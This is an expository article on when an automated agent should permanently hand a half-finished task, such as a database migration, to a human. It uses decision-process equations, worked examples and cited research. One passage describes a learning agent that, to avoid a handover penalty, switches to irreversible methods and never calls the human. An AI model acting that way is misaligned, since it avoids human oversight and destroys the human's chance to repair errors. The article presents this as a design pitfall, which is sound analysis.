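# Permanent handover to a human in the middle of a sequential task

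## What is a mid-task handover, and how does it differ from deferring a single decision?

A mid-task handover is a transfer of control from an automated agent to a human while a task is still under way. The agent works step by step and may hand over control at any step. In the simplest models, the person then keeps control to the end. This is called a permanent handover, or just a handover for short. Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, name driving, factory automation and healthcare as settings where people take over from machines in this way.

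Mid-task handover is related to "learning to defer", an older and simpler approach in which a program passes some individual decisions to an expert and makes the rest itself. Both involve choosing whether a machine or a person should act, but a method built for single decisions doesn't account for most of what matters in the middle of a task.

### A migration with an engineer on call

Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer database to a new system overnight. It has to copy the tables, make the company's applications write to both databases, check that the copies agree, point the applications at the new database and delete the old one. During the check, the agent finds four thousand records that do not match. It can try to repair them, or it can wake the on-call engineer, who will then run the rest of the migration herself.

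In the theory of sequential decisions, the *state* is the whole situation at a given step: which tables the agent has copied, where the applications write, how many records disagree, and how much of the night remains. An *action* is anything the agent or the engineer can do in that state, such as repairing a batch of records or rolling back the last stage. Each action brings a *reward*, a number that measures how good or bad its immediate result is. A clean finish might bring a large positive reward and every minute of downtime a small negative one. A *policy* is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or the probabilities of the possible actions. The *return* is the sum of the rewards, minus any penalties, from a given step to the end of the task. Because of chance, the same policy can produce different returns from the same state. The *value* of a state under a policy is the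 average of those returns, weighted by their probabilities.

The formal model that holds these parts together is the Markov decision process. Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Learning-to-defer for sequential medical decision-making under uncertainty*, use a version with a fixed last step $T$. It has a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution $p_0$ over starting states, and probabilities $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. If $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ picks action $a$ in state $s$, the return from step $t$ and the value of state $s$ at that step are

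$$G_t=\sum_{j=t}^{T} r(s_j,a_j), \qquad V^{\pi}_t(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t=s,\ \pi\,\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the expected value. Menkes and colleagues use an infinite sum and multiply the reward by another discount factor at each step, so later rewards count for less. The plain sum is enough for a migration that has to finish by morning.

"Markov" means that the probability of what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the task got there. The state must therefore include everything else that affects what happens next. If the agent cut off the ends of some long addresses an hour ago, the damaged addresses are part of the state, even if no one has noticed them. The engineer who takes over will see only part of the state at first and will have to find out the rest.

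The value of a state depends on the policy followed from it, so the half-finished migration has one value if the agent carries on and another if the engineer takes over.

### Deferring a single decision

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gave learning to defer its name. In its two-stage system, a model first either makes a prediction or outputs PASS. After a PASS, an outside decision-maker, who may have information the model lacks, decides the case. In one example, a model that screens for melanoma does badly on the non-pigmented kind. A rule based only on the model's confidence would send all such cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should predict anyway.

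In this respect the idea differs from rejection learning, which goes back to Chow in 1970 and lets a model decline any case for a fixed penalty. Madras and colleagues prove that the two problems are equivalent when the decision-maker has the same loss on every case. Doctors are better at some cases than others, so the penalty for passing a case on has to vary with the case.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, put the loss in a general form. Let $x$ be the input, $y$ the right answer, $h(x)$ the model's answer and $m$ the expert's. A second function, the rejector $r$, equals 0 where the model decides and 1 where it defers. The loss of the whole system is

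$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\ell\big(x,y,h(x)\big)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\ell_{\text{exp}}(x,y,m)\,\mathbf{1}[r(x)=1]\,\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The first term is the model's loss on the cases it keeps, and the second is the expert's cost on the cases it passes on. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs nothing, the best rule is to defer when the expert's chance of being right on this input is at least as high as the probability the model can give its best answer. A model that is right 80% of the time on some kind of X-ray should give way to a radiologist who is right 85% of the time, unless asking her costs more than the 0.05 she saves.

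A person can beat even a model that makes the best possible use of its input. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that the person has access to information that isn't in the model's input. For example, a doctor can talk to the patient.

This loss has no term for a next case. Mozannar and Sontag draw their cases independently from a single distribution, so sending patient 12 to the radiologist does not affect patient 13. In *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) charge a fee for each expert consulted and make a related assumption explicit, that buying an expert's answer does not change the probabilities of the outcome, just as a forecast does not change the weather. Their system learns from earlier rounds, so the learning is sequential, but the rounds are still separate decisions because a purchase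 in one round does not affect the outcome of the next.

One-shot deferral means passing on a separate decision that has no effect on later ones. A problem is sequential when a choice now changes the situation in which somebody has to choose later. This can happen even when the cases themselves are unrelated. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), each deferral adds to the human's workload, which affects how well she does on later cases. The method therefore has to treat the cases as a Markov decision process with her accumulated workload in the state.

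### One step, or all the rest

In the middle of a task, "let the human do it" can mean handing over a single decision or the rest of the task. Joshi and colleagues study the first kind, one-step deferral. In their example, the software recommends that a patient stay on pills, while the clinician would switch to an injection. If the method defers, the clinician's policy chooses the treatment for that time step only. At the next step, the software may choose again or defer again. In *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for learning to coordinate with experts, a coordination policy likewise chooses at every time step whether a novice or an expert controls the one body they share.

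A permanent handover happens only once in a task. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) models a system in which a small language model can, partway through an answer, pass the job to a larger one. The larger model finishes, and the small one gets no further turn. The larger model is a machine rather than a human, but as in the migration, the first worker either continues at each step or gives up control for good.

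*Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences* (Rayan and Tewari, 2025) describes both kinds of deferral for models that produce a long output piece by piece. In token-level deferral, the expert supplies one uncertain token (a word or part of a word, in text), and the model continues with that token in its context. One early correction can prevent later errors. In one-time deferral, a rule picks a position $j$ in the output, and the expert produces everything from $j$ onwards. Deferring the whole output is one end of this scale, where $j$ is the first position. At the other end, $j$ is just past the last position and the model produces everything. The paper's basic rule picks $j$ based on the input, whereas Shaikh's model makes a new decision at each step based on the evidence so far, which is closer to what an agent in the middle of a migration has to do.

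In Menkes and colleagues' model, the human, not the agent, decides when to step in, and then takes over for $h$ steps. When $h=1$, this is one-step deferral, and when $h$ covers all the remaining steps, it amounts to a permanent handover. Robotics also uses both forms. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, covers both requests for a one-step human correction and handing control to an operator.

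| | One-shot deferral | One-step deferral | Permanent handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts next | The human, on this one case | The human, for one step | The human |
| Who acts after that | Nobody: the case ends there, and the next one starts afresh | The agent, unless it defers again | The human, to the end of the task |
| What the rule compares | The model's expected loss on this case with the expert's expected loss plus any fee | The value of a human step now with that of an agent step now, given the same later rule for sharing control | The human's expected return to the end, less the cost of her time, with the expected return if the agent takes another step and can still hand over later |

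One-step deferral, the middle column, already takes into account consequences through to the end of the task. Joshi and colleagues compare deferring now with deferring one step later, and in both cases they assume the same mixture of software and clinician from then on. Because the true course of the illness is uncertain, they repeat the comparison over many plausible models of it. The method defers if deferring now comes out better, after a fixed penalty for deferral, in a large enough share of those models. A permanent handover differs in who acts afterwards, because the human takes all the remaining steps.

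### What a half-finished task changes

Suppose a clean finish to the migration is worth 100 and any other outcome is worth nothing. Three stages remain, and the engineer's time costs 2 per stage. If she takes over now, she finishes cleanly with probability 0.95. The handover value is her expected return to the end minus the cost of her time, or 95 − 6 = 89.

Now let the agent do one more stage and then hand over. If the stage goes well, the engineer has the same chance of a clean finish with only two stages to do, which is worth 95 − 4 = 91. If it goes badly, the agent's repair has overwritten good records, and she can save the migration only half the time: 50 − 4 = 46. With a 90% chance that the stage goes well, waiting is worth 0.9 × 91 + 0.1 × 46 = 86.5, so the agent should hand over at once. With a 98% chance, waiting is worth 90.1 and the agent should do the stage. The break-even point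 is a little under 96%. (A full calculation would also let the agent keep going after a good stage, which can only raise the value of waiting.)

The gap between 91 and 46 comes entirely from what the agent did before the engineer arrived. A radiologist who gets a deferred X-ray sees the same X-ray she would have seen without the model, but the engineer gets a database that the agent has already changed. In experiments with coding agents, the receiver also inherits changed work. In *The Handoff Tax* (2026), one model works on a software repository up to a switch point and another model finishes. The second model may get the first one's full record, a summary of it or no record, but the first model's edits always stay in the files. *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs* (2026) defines task takeover as continuing another agent's unfinished work from the progress already made. It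 gives six receiving models the same histories and handoff points, because otherwise a difference between two receivers could come from what they inherited.

Some models of permanent handover leave this out. Shaikh assumes that the larger model succeeds with a fixed probability, regardless of the evidence about the smaller one's progress. That seems reasonable for a question the larger model can answer from scratch, but it would be a poor assumption if the larger model had to take over a half-finished database migration.

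The agent can hand over now, hand over later or never hand over, and a rule that compares only handing over now with letting the agent finish ignores the second option. Shaikh derives this short-sighted rule first, then points out that it leaves out the value of waiting. Another step brings new evidence about whether the agent will succeed, and that evidence may make a handover unnecessary. Waiting has this value even though the agent's estimate of its own success will, on average, be the same after the next step as before it. He compares it to a stock option, which has value even though nobody expects the price to move one way rather than the other. The argument against waiting is the 46 given above. Joshi and colleagues describe the same tension in medicine, where deferring too late can lead to irreversible harm and deferring too early adds to the clinician's burden.

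For one-shot deferral, it is enough to know how often the human is right on cases like this one. For a handover, that number can be misleading. The engineer's first move might be to roll back two stages and start the copy again. Scored as a single step, this looks like a mistake because it throws away an hour's work, but it may be the start of the safest route to a clean finish. A single-step score can also be too favourable, if she is good at repairing records but careless about the final switch at four in the morning. The value of a handover depends on her whole policy from this state onwards, including how she deals with states that only her own actions will bring about.

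After a permanent handover, the rest of the task depends only on the human's behaviour and the state in which the agent left it. An agent that might get control back has to estimate how both parties will behave. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) includes a benchmark in which the human is in charge from beginning to end. Because she never delegates to the AI, the error in its recommendations doesn't affect the outcome, and the calculation can leave it out.

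Finally, how much work a handover leaves for the human depends on when it happens. A radiologist takes about as long to read an X-ray whether it comes first or last in the queue, but if the agent wakes an engineer at the first stage of a migration, she has the whole night's work to do. Rayan and Tewari object to deferring whole outputs for the same reason, since the expert's work grows with the length of the output even if only a small part of it is wrong. In their example, an expert who labels the parts of speech in a paragraph could save time by labelling only the few uncertain sentences.

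Other models account for the remaining steps differently, which can change when it is best to hand over. Menkes and colleagues apply the same penalty to each takeover, however long it lasts. Shaikh's model applies a single penalty for the handover and a further one for every step the smaller model takes, so having many steps left is a reason to hand over early. If the human is an engineer paid by the hour, the remaining steps cost money whether she or the agent does them. Her hour usually costs more than the agent's, so having many steps left is then a reason to wait.

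## How is a policy that can hand over to a human valued?

In the migration example, the agent faced a single choice between waking the engineer now and doing one more stage first. A full policy specifies that choice for every state the task might reach. Its value must account for the agent's work before the handover, the human's work after it, and the chance that the agent never hands over.

### The value of a fixed handover rule

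Suppose the agent follows a policy $\pi$, the human would follow a policy $\mu$, and neither of them changes. The task has steps 1 to $T$, and it helps to write the payment for the final result separately, as $g(s)$ for a task that ends in state $s$. If the human's time costs $c$ per step, the handover value of state $s$ at step $t$ is

$$H_t(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t}^{T}\big(r(s_j,a_j)-c\big)+g(s_{T+1})\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\ \mu\right].$$

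The sum stops early if the task does.

A handover rule $\delta$ gives 1 for the states in which the agent hands over and 0 for the rest. Let $\tau$ be the first step at which the rule gives 1, or $T+1$ if it never does. The return splits at $\tau$, with the agent's rewards before it and the human's rewards, less her pay, from then on. Because the process is Markov, the average of the human's part depends only on the state $s_\tau$ that the agent leaves her, and that average is $H_\tau(s_\tau)$. The value of the rule is therefore

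$$V^{\delta}_t(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=t}^{\tau-1} r(s_j,a_j)+H_\tau(s_\tau)\;\Big|\;s_t=s,\ \pi\right],$$

where $H_{T+1}(s)=g(s)$ covers a task that the agent finishes itself. The same value, one step at a time, is

$$V^{\delta}_t(s)=\begin{cases}H_t(s) & \text{if } \delta_t(s)=1,\\[2pt] \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+V^{\delta}_{t+1}(s')\mid a\sim\pi\big] & \text{if } \delta_t(s)=0.\end{cases}$$

Cheng and Huan (2025), in *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design*, derive a recursion of this form for a laboratory that decides after each measurement whether to take another. Their reward for stopping is the information gained so far minus the cost of the experiments. For a policy that can hand over to a human, the handover value replaces this reward. Rayan and Tewari similarly split the loss of one-time deferral into the model's loss on the output before the deferral point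 and the expert's cost from that point on, which can depend on what the model has already written.

Suppose a three-stage task pays 100 if it ends sound and 0 otherwise. In each stage the agent works, it keeps a sound task sound with probability 0.9 and otherwise damages it. If the agent works another stage on a damaged task, it wrecks the task. The human makes no new errors and costs 12 for each stage she works. She repairs damage in one stage with probability 0.6, and if the repair fails, the task is wrecked. A wrecked task ends at once.

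If she takes over a sound task, she is certain to finish it, so its handover value is 100 less her pay:

- three stages left: 100 − 36 = 64
- two stages left: 100 − 24 = 76
- one stage left: 100 − 12 = 88

With one stage left, a damaged task is worth −12 + 0.6 × 100 = 48 once she has control. With two stages left, a successful repair leaves a sound task with one stage to go, which is worth 88, so the damaged task is worth −12 + 0.6 × 88 = 40.8.

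These figures are enough to value any rule that decides whether to hand over based only on the stage, not on the condition of the task. Handing over at the start is worth 64. Handing over after stage 1 is worth 0.9 × 76 + 0.1 × 40.8 = 72.48. After stage 2, the task is sound with probability 0.81, damaged with probability 0.09 and wrecked with probability 0.1, so handing over then is worth 0.81 × 88 + 0.09 × 48 = 75.60. Never handing over is worth 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 = 72.90.

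The best clock rule calls the human for the last stage, when she can still repair damage from stage 2 and only has to work one stage. It would be the right rule for an agent that could not detect damage. This agent can detect damage, and it does considerably better by using that information.

### The best rule

The way to find the best rule is to start at the end of the task and work backwards. Write $V^*_t(s)$ for the value of a state under the best handover rule. At the end there is nothing left to decide, so $V^*_{T+1}(s)=g(s)$. At any earlier step, the continuation value is

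$$C_t(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+V^*_{t+1}(s')\mid a\sim\pi\big],$$

and the value of the state is the larger of the two options:

$$V^*_t(s)=\max\{H_t(s),\,C_t(s)\}.$$

The continuation value at step $t$ depends on the best value at step $t+1$, which already allows for a later handover, so the calculation has to run backwards from the last step. Because the only reward in the three-stage task is the final payment, the continuation value there is the average of the values one stage later.

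| Before stage | Condition | Handover value | Continuation value | Best choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Sound | 88 | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90 | Carry on | 90 |
| 3 | Damaged | 48 | 0 | Hand over | 48 |
| 2 | Sound | 76 | 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 48 = 85.8 | Carry on | 85.8 |
| 2 | Damaged | 40.8 | 0 | Hand over | 40.8 |
| 1 | Sound | 64 | 0.9 × 85.8 + 0.1 × 40.8 = 81.30 | Carry on | 81.30 |

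The best policy hands over only when damage appears, and it is worth 81.30. Adding up the possible histories gives the same answer. The agent gets through all three stages with probability 0.729 and earns 100, which contributes 72.90. Damage appears in stage 1 with probability 0.1 and leaves the human a task worth 40.8, which contributes 4.08. It first appears in stage 2 with probability 0.09 and leaves the human a task worth 48, which contributes 4.32. Damage in stage 3 comes too late for anyone to repair and contributes nothing.

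The human takes over in 19% of tasks. She works an average of 0.25 stages per task, compared with three if she does the whole task herself, and 84.3% of tasks are sound at the end.

The result changes if each stage the human does subtracts 9 from the value instead of 12. A sound task before stage 3 is then worth 91 if the human finishes it and 90 if the agent does, so the best rule hands over the last stage even when nothing has gone wrong. Under this rule, the task is worth 82.86 at the start. A rule that ignored later handovers would compare handing over now (100 − 27 = 73) with letting the agent finish alone (72.9). It would hand over at the start and get 73, nearly ten less than the best rule.

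Choosing when to hand over permanently is an optimal stopping problem. In such a problem, a process runs until someone stops it and collects a reward that depends on its state at that moment. The decision to stop can use only what has happened so far. Here the process is the agent's work on the task, stopping means handing over, and the reward is the handover value. The best rule is therefore the stopping time $\tau$ that maximises the expectation of $\sum_{j<\tau} r(s_j,a_j)+H_\tau(s_\tau)$. *TACIT-Switch* (Lei and Huang, 2026) also treats the transfer from a small language model to a larger one, which it calls a "permanent handoff", as a stopping problem.

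According to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), deferring can recover the most utility before the agent commits itself, and may recover less as side effects build up. This decline occurs in the three-stage task, where damage in stage 1 cuts the value of handing over before stage 2 from 76 to 40.8. But while the task stays sound, the handover value rises from 64 before stage 1 to 76 before stage 2 and 88 before stage 3, because the human has fewer stages left to do. An agent can therefore gain by waiting to hand over, even if it learns nothing in the meantime.

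For a fixed way of choosing experiments, Cheng and Huan prove that the laboratory should stop exactly when the reward for stopping is at least the continuation value. They contrast this with a fixed threshold that stops once the accumulated reward reaches 1.8, using three runs of one simulated problem. One run stops after a single experiment and misses larger rewards later. Another never reaches 1.8 and continues past its best point, and the third stops near its best point only by luck. A fixed threshold also does badly in the three-stage task. An agent that hands over once the handover value reaches 80 keeps every damaged task, because the handover value of those is only 40.8 or 48, and gives the human the sound ones before stage 3. This rule is worth 0.81 × 88 = 71.28, which is less than having no human.

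### Handing over as one more action

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns a policy from rewards, usually has no separate notion of stopping, so to use its methods one adds a "hand over" action to the agent's list. Taking this action in state $s$ at step $t$ gives a reward of $H_t(s)$ and moves the process to an absorbing state, which it never leaves and where every further reward is 0. The value of handing over is therefore $H_t(s)$, and the value of carrying on is $C_t(s)$. The standard equation for the best policy takes the larger of the two, so it is the same as the stopping equation.

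*In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* (Russo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses this construction for a program that searches for an unknown quantity, such as the place in a region with the most copper in the soil. Each query subtracts 1 from the total reward. The stop action ends the search and gives a reward proportional to the probability that the program's answer is close enough. The value equation has the same two branches, except that the program also chooses its next query if it continues.

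The handover is permanent because it leads to an absorbing state. Joshi and colleagues also add a "defer" action, but theirs lasts only one step, so it leads to an ordinary state. Counting the whole handover value as one sum is a bookkeeping choice that does not change the expected total. The model could instead track who is in control, let control pass only from agent to human, and charge the human's pay stage by stage. Cheng and Huan prove a similar equivalence for their laboratory, where information can be credited after each experiment or all at the end.

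The same equation can include further options. In *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026), an oversight program can continue, hand off or quit, and the right choice is the one with the highest expected utility, where quitting is worth zero. The paper calls the difference in expected utility between handing off and continuing the "advantage" of the intervention. A failure score measures only how badly continuing would go, so it leaves out the expected utility of handing off.

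The option to quit matters more in long tasks. Suppose the example is longer and damage appears with eight stages to go. The human's repair lowers the total value by 12 and, with probability 0.6, leaves a sound task with seven stages to go, worth 100 − 84 = 16. Handing over is worth −12 + 0.6 × 16 = −2.4, so quitting is better. The repair takes only one stage, but a permanent handover also commits the human to the other seven. Returning control after the repair could avoid that extra work.

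### Why the option cannot lower the value

The claim is that no handover rule has a higher value than $V^*$, in any state or at any step. The proof runs backwards like the calculation. At the end of the task, every rule has the value $g(s)$, so the claim holds there. Suppose it holds at step $t+1$, and take any rule $\delta$ in state $s$ at step $t$. If $\delta$ hands over, its value is $H_t(s)$, which cannot exceed the larger of $H_t(s)$ and $C_t(s)$. If $\delta$ carries on, then

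$$V^{\delta}_t(s)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+V^{\delta}_{t+1}(s')\big]\le \mathbb{E}\big[r(s,a)+V^{*}_{t+1}(s')\big]=C_t(s),$$

which cannot exceed the larger of the two either. The claim therefore holds at step $t$, and by repeating the argument at every step back to the start. The rule that hands over exactly when $H_t(s)\ge C_t(s)$ reaches the bound.

"Never hand over" and "hand over at once" are both handover rules. The first is worth the agent's value alone, $V^{\pi}_1(s)$, and the second is worth $H_1(s)$. It follows that

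$$V^*_1(s)\ \ge\ \max\{V^{\pi}_1(s),\,H_1(s)\}.$$

In the example, 81.30 exceeds both 72.90 and 64. The option to hand over adds nothing to the larger of those two values if the same party is the better choice in every state the task can reach.

The guarantee holds only on average. When the agent damages a task and the human's repair fails, the return is −12, whereas the agent alone would have ended with 0. The guarantee also requires the true values of $H$ and $C$. If somebody enters the human's cost as 3 per stage instead of 12, handing over at the start appears best, but the policy's actual return is 64, which is 8.90 less than the agent would get alone. Shaikh proves a bound on this kind of loss for his model, where the excess cost depends on how closely the agent's stated probabilities of its own success match the actual frequencies (its calibration). Estimating the human's return is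 a separate and harder problem.

The proof also assumes that the human performs the same under every rule. *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage* (Straitouri, Singla and colleagues, 2021) points out that switching adds to a person's mental load, so her policy may get worse in ways that do not appear in records of her working alone.

### A price or a budget

Organisations often have a fixed amount of expert time rather than a price for it, so Lei and Huang maximise the success rate subject to a cap on average cost. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), which studies agents that consult a stronger model, uses a fixed penalty per consultation and treats it as a Lagrangian relaxation of a budget. Lagrangian relaxation replaces a limit on a resource with a penalty for each unit used, and raises the penalty until use falls within the limit.

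In the three-stage task, the best rule at a price of 12 uses 0.25 of a human stage on average and succeeds 84.3% of the time. No other handover rule can succeed more often with the same amount of the human's time or less, because it would have a higher value at that price. At a price of 9, the best rule uses 1.06 human stages on average and succeeds 92.4% of the time.

A budget of half a stage falls between what these two rules use, and changing the penalty only switches the policy from one rule to the other. Choosing between the rules at random for each task, with a 31% chance of the one that exceeds the budget, uses the whole budget on average and raises success to 86.8%. Russo and colleagues likewise have to assume that random mixing is allowed before they can prove that the penalized and constrained versions of their search problem have the same optimum.

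Under a budget, the no-loss result also applies only to comparisons with rules that stay within that budget. Lei and Huang tested their method in a ten-step simulation in which a step costs 1 with the small model and 3 with the large one, and the average cost of a task may not exceed 16. The small model alone succeeded in 44.59% of tasks, the large one in 84.88%, and learned permanent handover in 73.52%. Using the large model for all ten steps would cost 30, which exceeds the limit. At almost the same cost as learned handover, choosing a model before the task began gave 62.40%, and making one decision after a fixed number of steps gave 66.13%. The theory predicts this order when evidence arrives during the task, though the simulation was built to supply such evidence.

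Discounting can distort the comparison between a handover's cost and its benefit, because the cost comes immediately and the benefit often comes at the end of the task. A handover that costs 10 now and adds 15 to a payment ten steps away is worth making. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, the 15 counts as about 9, so the handover no longer looks worthwhile. *Ask Your Advisor* leaves out discounting because it would push the policy towards later consultation.

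### Training the agent with the handover in view

So far the agent's own policy has been fixed, and only the handover rule was open to choice. Joshi and colleagues work this way because regulations may prevent a hospital from adapting its treatment software to a new site. If the agent can still learn, the best policy also chooses its actions:

$$V_t(s)=\max\Big\{H_t(s),\ \max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')\Big]\Big\}.$$

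The possibility of a later handover affects which actions are worth taking. Suppose the agent in the example has a second way to work a stage. Its original method is reversible, in that an error damages the task but leaves it repairable. The new method is irreversible: it keeps a sound task sound with probability 0.92 and otherwise ruins it beyond repair.

An agent that learns to work alone will choose the irreversible method every time, because it cannot repair damage. Its value is 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.92 × 100 = 77.87. Adding a handover rule after training does not raise this value, because the human cannot repair the agent's errors either.

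An agent trained to account for the handover makes different choices. In stage 3 it uses the irreversible method, worth 92, because nobody will be left to repair an error. In stage 2 the reversible method is worth 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 48 = 87.6, and the irreversible one 0.92 × 92 = 84.64. In stage 1 the reversible method is worth 0.9 × 87.6 + 0.1 × 40.8 = 82.92, and the irreversible one 0.92 × 87.6 = 80.59. The agent therefore uses the reversible method for the first two stages and the irreversible method for the last, which raises the task's value from 77.87 to 82.92.

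Straitouri and colleagues take a similar approach to training a machine driver. The human's policy stays fixed while they train the machine's policy together with the rule for sharing control, with a penalty for giving control to either party. Training starts from records of the human driving alone, then continues with the two driving together to capture any effect that switching control has on the human. In a simulated driving task, this method did better than several alternatives, including an extension of an earlier method whose machine policies were pre-trained for full automation. Because control can pass back and forth in their model, the result is stronger evidence for joint training than for permanent handover.

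If the partner is fixed, a penalty on handovers changes only where control passes. *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (2021) reverses the roles in a small grid-world example, where software can override a simulated human. At a high penalty, the software stepped in only when the human was about to walk into water and lose 10 points. As the penalty fell, it stepped in on more squares to guide the human to the goal.

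An agent that is still learning can also avoid the penalty by changing how it works. When each handover in the three-stage task carries a penalty of 30, the fixed agent with the reversible method still hands over damaged tasks, since they are worth 10.8 or 18 even after the penalty. The learning agent switches to the irreversible method in all three stages to avoid the errors that a human could have repaired. It never calls the human, but the task is worth 77.87 instead of 82.92.

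*Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) applies such a penalty to the step at which a human takes the wheel, on the assumption that people step in only when the agent is driving badly. The human's later steps carry no penalty. *Res-HIL* (2026), which trains robots to handle objects, spreads the penalty over the last few steps before an intervention and penalises the final one most. It counts only the first few interventions in each attempt, so that the total penalty does not outweigh the reward for finishing the task. A failed attempt brings a separate penalty, which discourages the behaviour in the example because wrecking the task also lowers the agent's return.

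A flat penalty for handing over is the same whether the handover saves a task or interrupts good work. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes an alternative from Pan and colleagues, who train an agent to decide when to abstain. The agent gains credit for abstaining if the attempt would have failed and loses credit if it would have succeeded.

Joint training can also go wrong early on. Suppose an untrained agent keeps a sound task sound only half the time. Doing stage 1 and then handing over is worth 0.5 × 76 + 0.5 × 40.8 = 58.4, less than the 64 from an immediate handover. The agent therefore hands over every task at the start, gets no practice, and never becomes good enough for carrying on to be worthwhile. Cheng and Huan found the same failure in their laboratory problem, where poor choices of experiment made stopping early look best. They force the program to continue at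 first, then gradually let it stop by its own estimate as training goes on. This helped most in problems where later experiments depended strongly on earlier ones.

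## What is the human's expected return, and how is it estimated?

The three-stage example assumed that the human repairs damage 60% of the time and costs 12 per stage. In a real system, someone has to estimate these numbers for the engineer who will take over, based on how she usually works. Numbers for an ideal expert might overstate the return, because no such expert will be available.

### The value of one person's policy

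The engineer's handover value follows from her policy $\mu$ one step at a time:

$$H_t(s)=\sum_a \mu_t(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)-c+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,H_{t+1}(s')\Big],\qquad H_{T+1}(s)=g(s).$$

For an ideal expert, the average over actions becomes a maximum, so the result can never be lower.

Suppose the engineer has two ways to repair damage. Restoring from a backup works 80% of the time, and patching the records by hand works 40% of the time. She uses each about half the time, which gives the 60% success rate in the example. An ideal expert would always restore from the backup and succeed 80% of the time.

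| Stages left | Sound task | Damaged task, this engineer | Damaged task, ideal expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 48 | 68 |
| 2 | 76 | 40.8 | 58.4 |
| 3 | 64 | 33.6 | 48.8 |
| 8 | 4 | −2.4 | 0.8 |

Each extra stage lowers the value of a sound task by 12 but that of a damaged task by only 7.2, because she works the later stages of a damaged task only if the repair succeeds. With eight stages left, an agent that used the ideal expert's 0.8 would hand over a task that it should abandon.

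The same mistake can affect how the agent works before any handover. The learning agent of the last section used its reversible method in stage 2 because the engineer could repair the damage. That method is worthwhile only if she repairs more than about 30% of damaged tasks. If its designers trained it with a simulated expert who always succeeds, the agent would use the reversible method even for a human who nearly always fails.

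### Working from records of human decisions

The obvious way to estimate the human's expected return is from a log in which each entry gives the state, the person's action, the reward and the next state. Counting how often people took each action in each state gives an estimate of $\mu$, and counting which states followed gives an estimate of $P$. The handover value can then be calculated from these estimates with the equation above.

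The counts are often small, which makes the estimates uncertain. If the log holds 50 damaged tasks with one stage left and the engineer repaired 30 of them, the estimated repair rate is 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.07. The handover value of 48 then has a 95% margin of roughly 14 either way. Joshi and colleagues compare many plausible models of the illness to account for this kind of uncertainty. In one of their HIV case studies, using only one such model cut the average return from 14.8 to 9.3, though it made almost no difference in a small synthetic task. The expert policy in that HIV case study was a second-line therapy from standard medical guidelines, so the figures apply to clinicians who follow those guidelines. A clinic whose clinicians often depart from them would need its own estimates.

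A fitted model can also be wrong when the log omits something that persists from step to step, such as who was working. Suppose two engineers share the on-call rota equally, and the first repairs 90% of damage while the second repairs 50%. A task that needs two repairs in a row succeeds 81% of the time with the first engineer and 25% with the second, or 53% on average. A model fitted to their pooled records uses 70% for each repair, so it predicts 49%.

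Pooling can hide much larger differences. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) includes a test on images labelled by three groups of real annotators, with noise added so that each group was reliable on only four of the ten kinds of image. Each group was right 43–45% of the time overall, so judging by the averages, it would not matter which one to ask. The learned policy matched images to groups, and the experts it consulted were substantially more accurate than these averages.

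Off-policy evaluation avoids fitting a model of the task. It takes records of people who followed some other policy $\beta$ and reweights them to estimate what $\mu$ would have earned. If record $i$ starts in the state of interest at step $t$ and has return $G_i$, net of the cost of the human's time, the simplest version is

$$\hat H_t(s)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{j=t}^{T}\frac{\mu_j(a_{ij}\mid s_{ij})}{\beta_j(a_{ij}\mid s_{ij})}\right)G_i .$$

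The method gives a record more weight if this engineer would have been more likely than the people in the log to take the recorded actions. It needs every action she might take to appear in the records, and it becomes very noisy in long tasks. For example, if the people in the log chose at random between two actions at each step and she would always choose the same one, only one ten-step record in 1,024 would, on average, match all her choices and be useful. If the log records the engineer's own actions, every weight is 1 and the estimate is the average of her past returns from that state.

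Either method needs records of humans in similar states, and getting these is the hardest part of estimating the return from a handover. A company may have hundreds of records of engineers running whole migrations, but those engineers never had to work from a database in which software had cut off the ends of the addresses. Reweighting the records cannot make up for a state that never occurs in them. The engineer who takes over would also know less about the job than somebody who had run it from the start. Records of past handovers are closer to what is needed, but somebody chose which tasks to hand over. If the operators woke her only for damage that looked easy to repair, her record will overstate how well she would do on other tasks.

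### Simulated experts and replayed tasks

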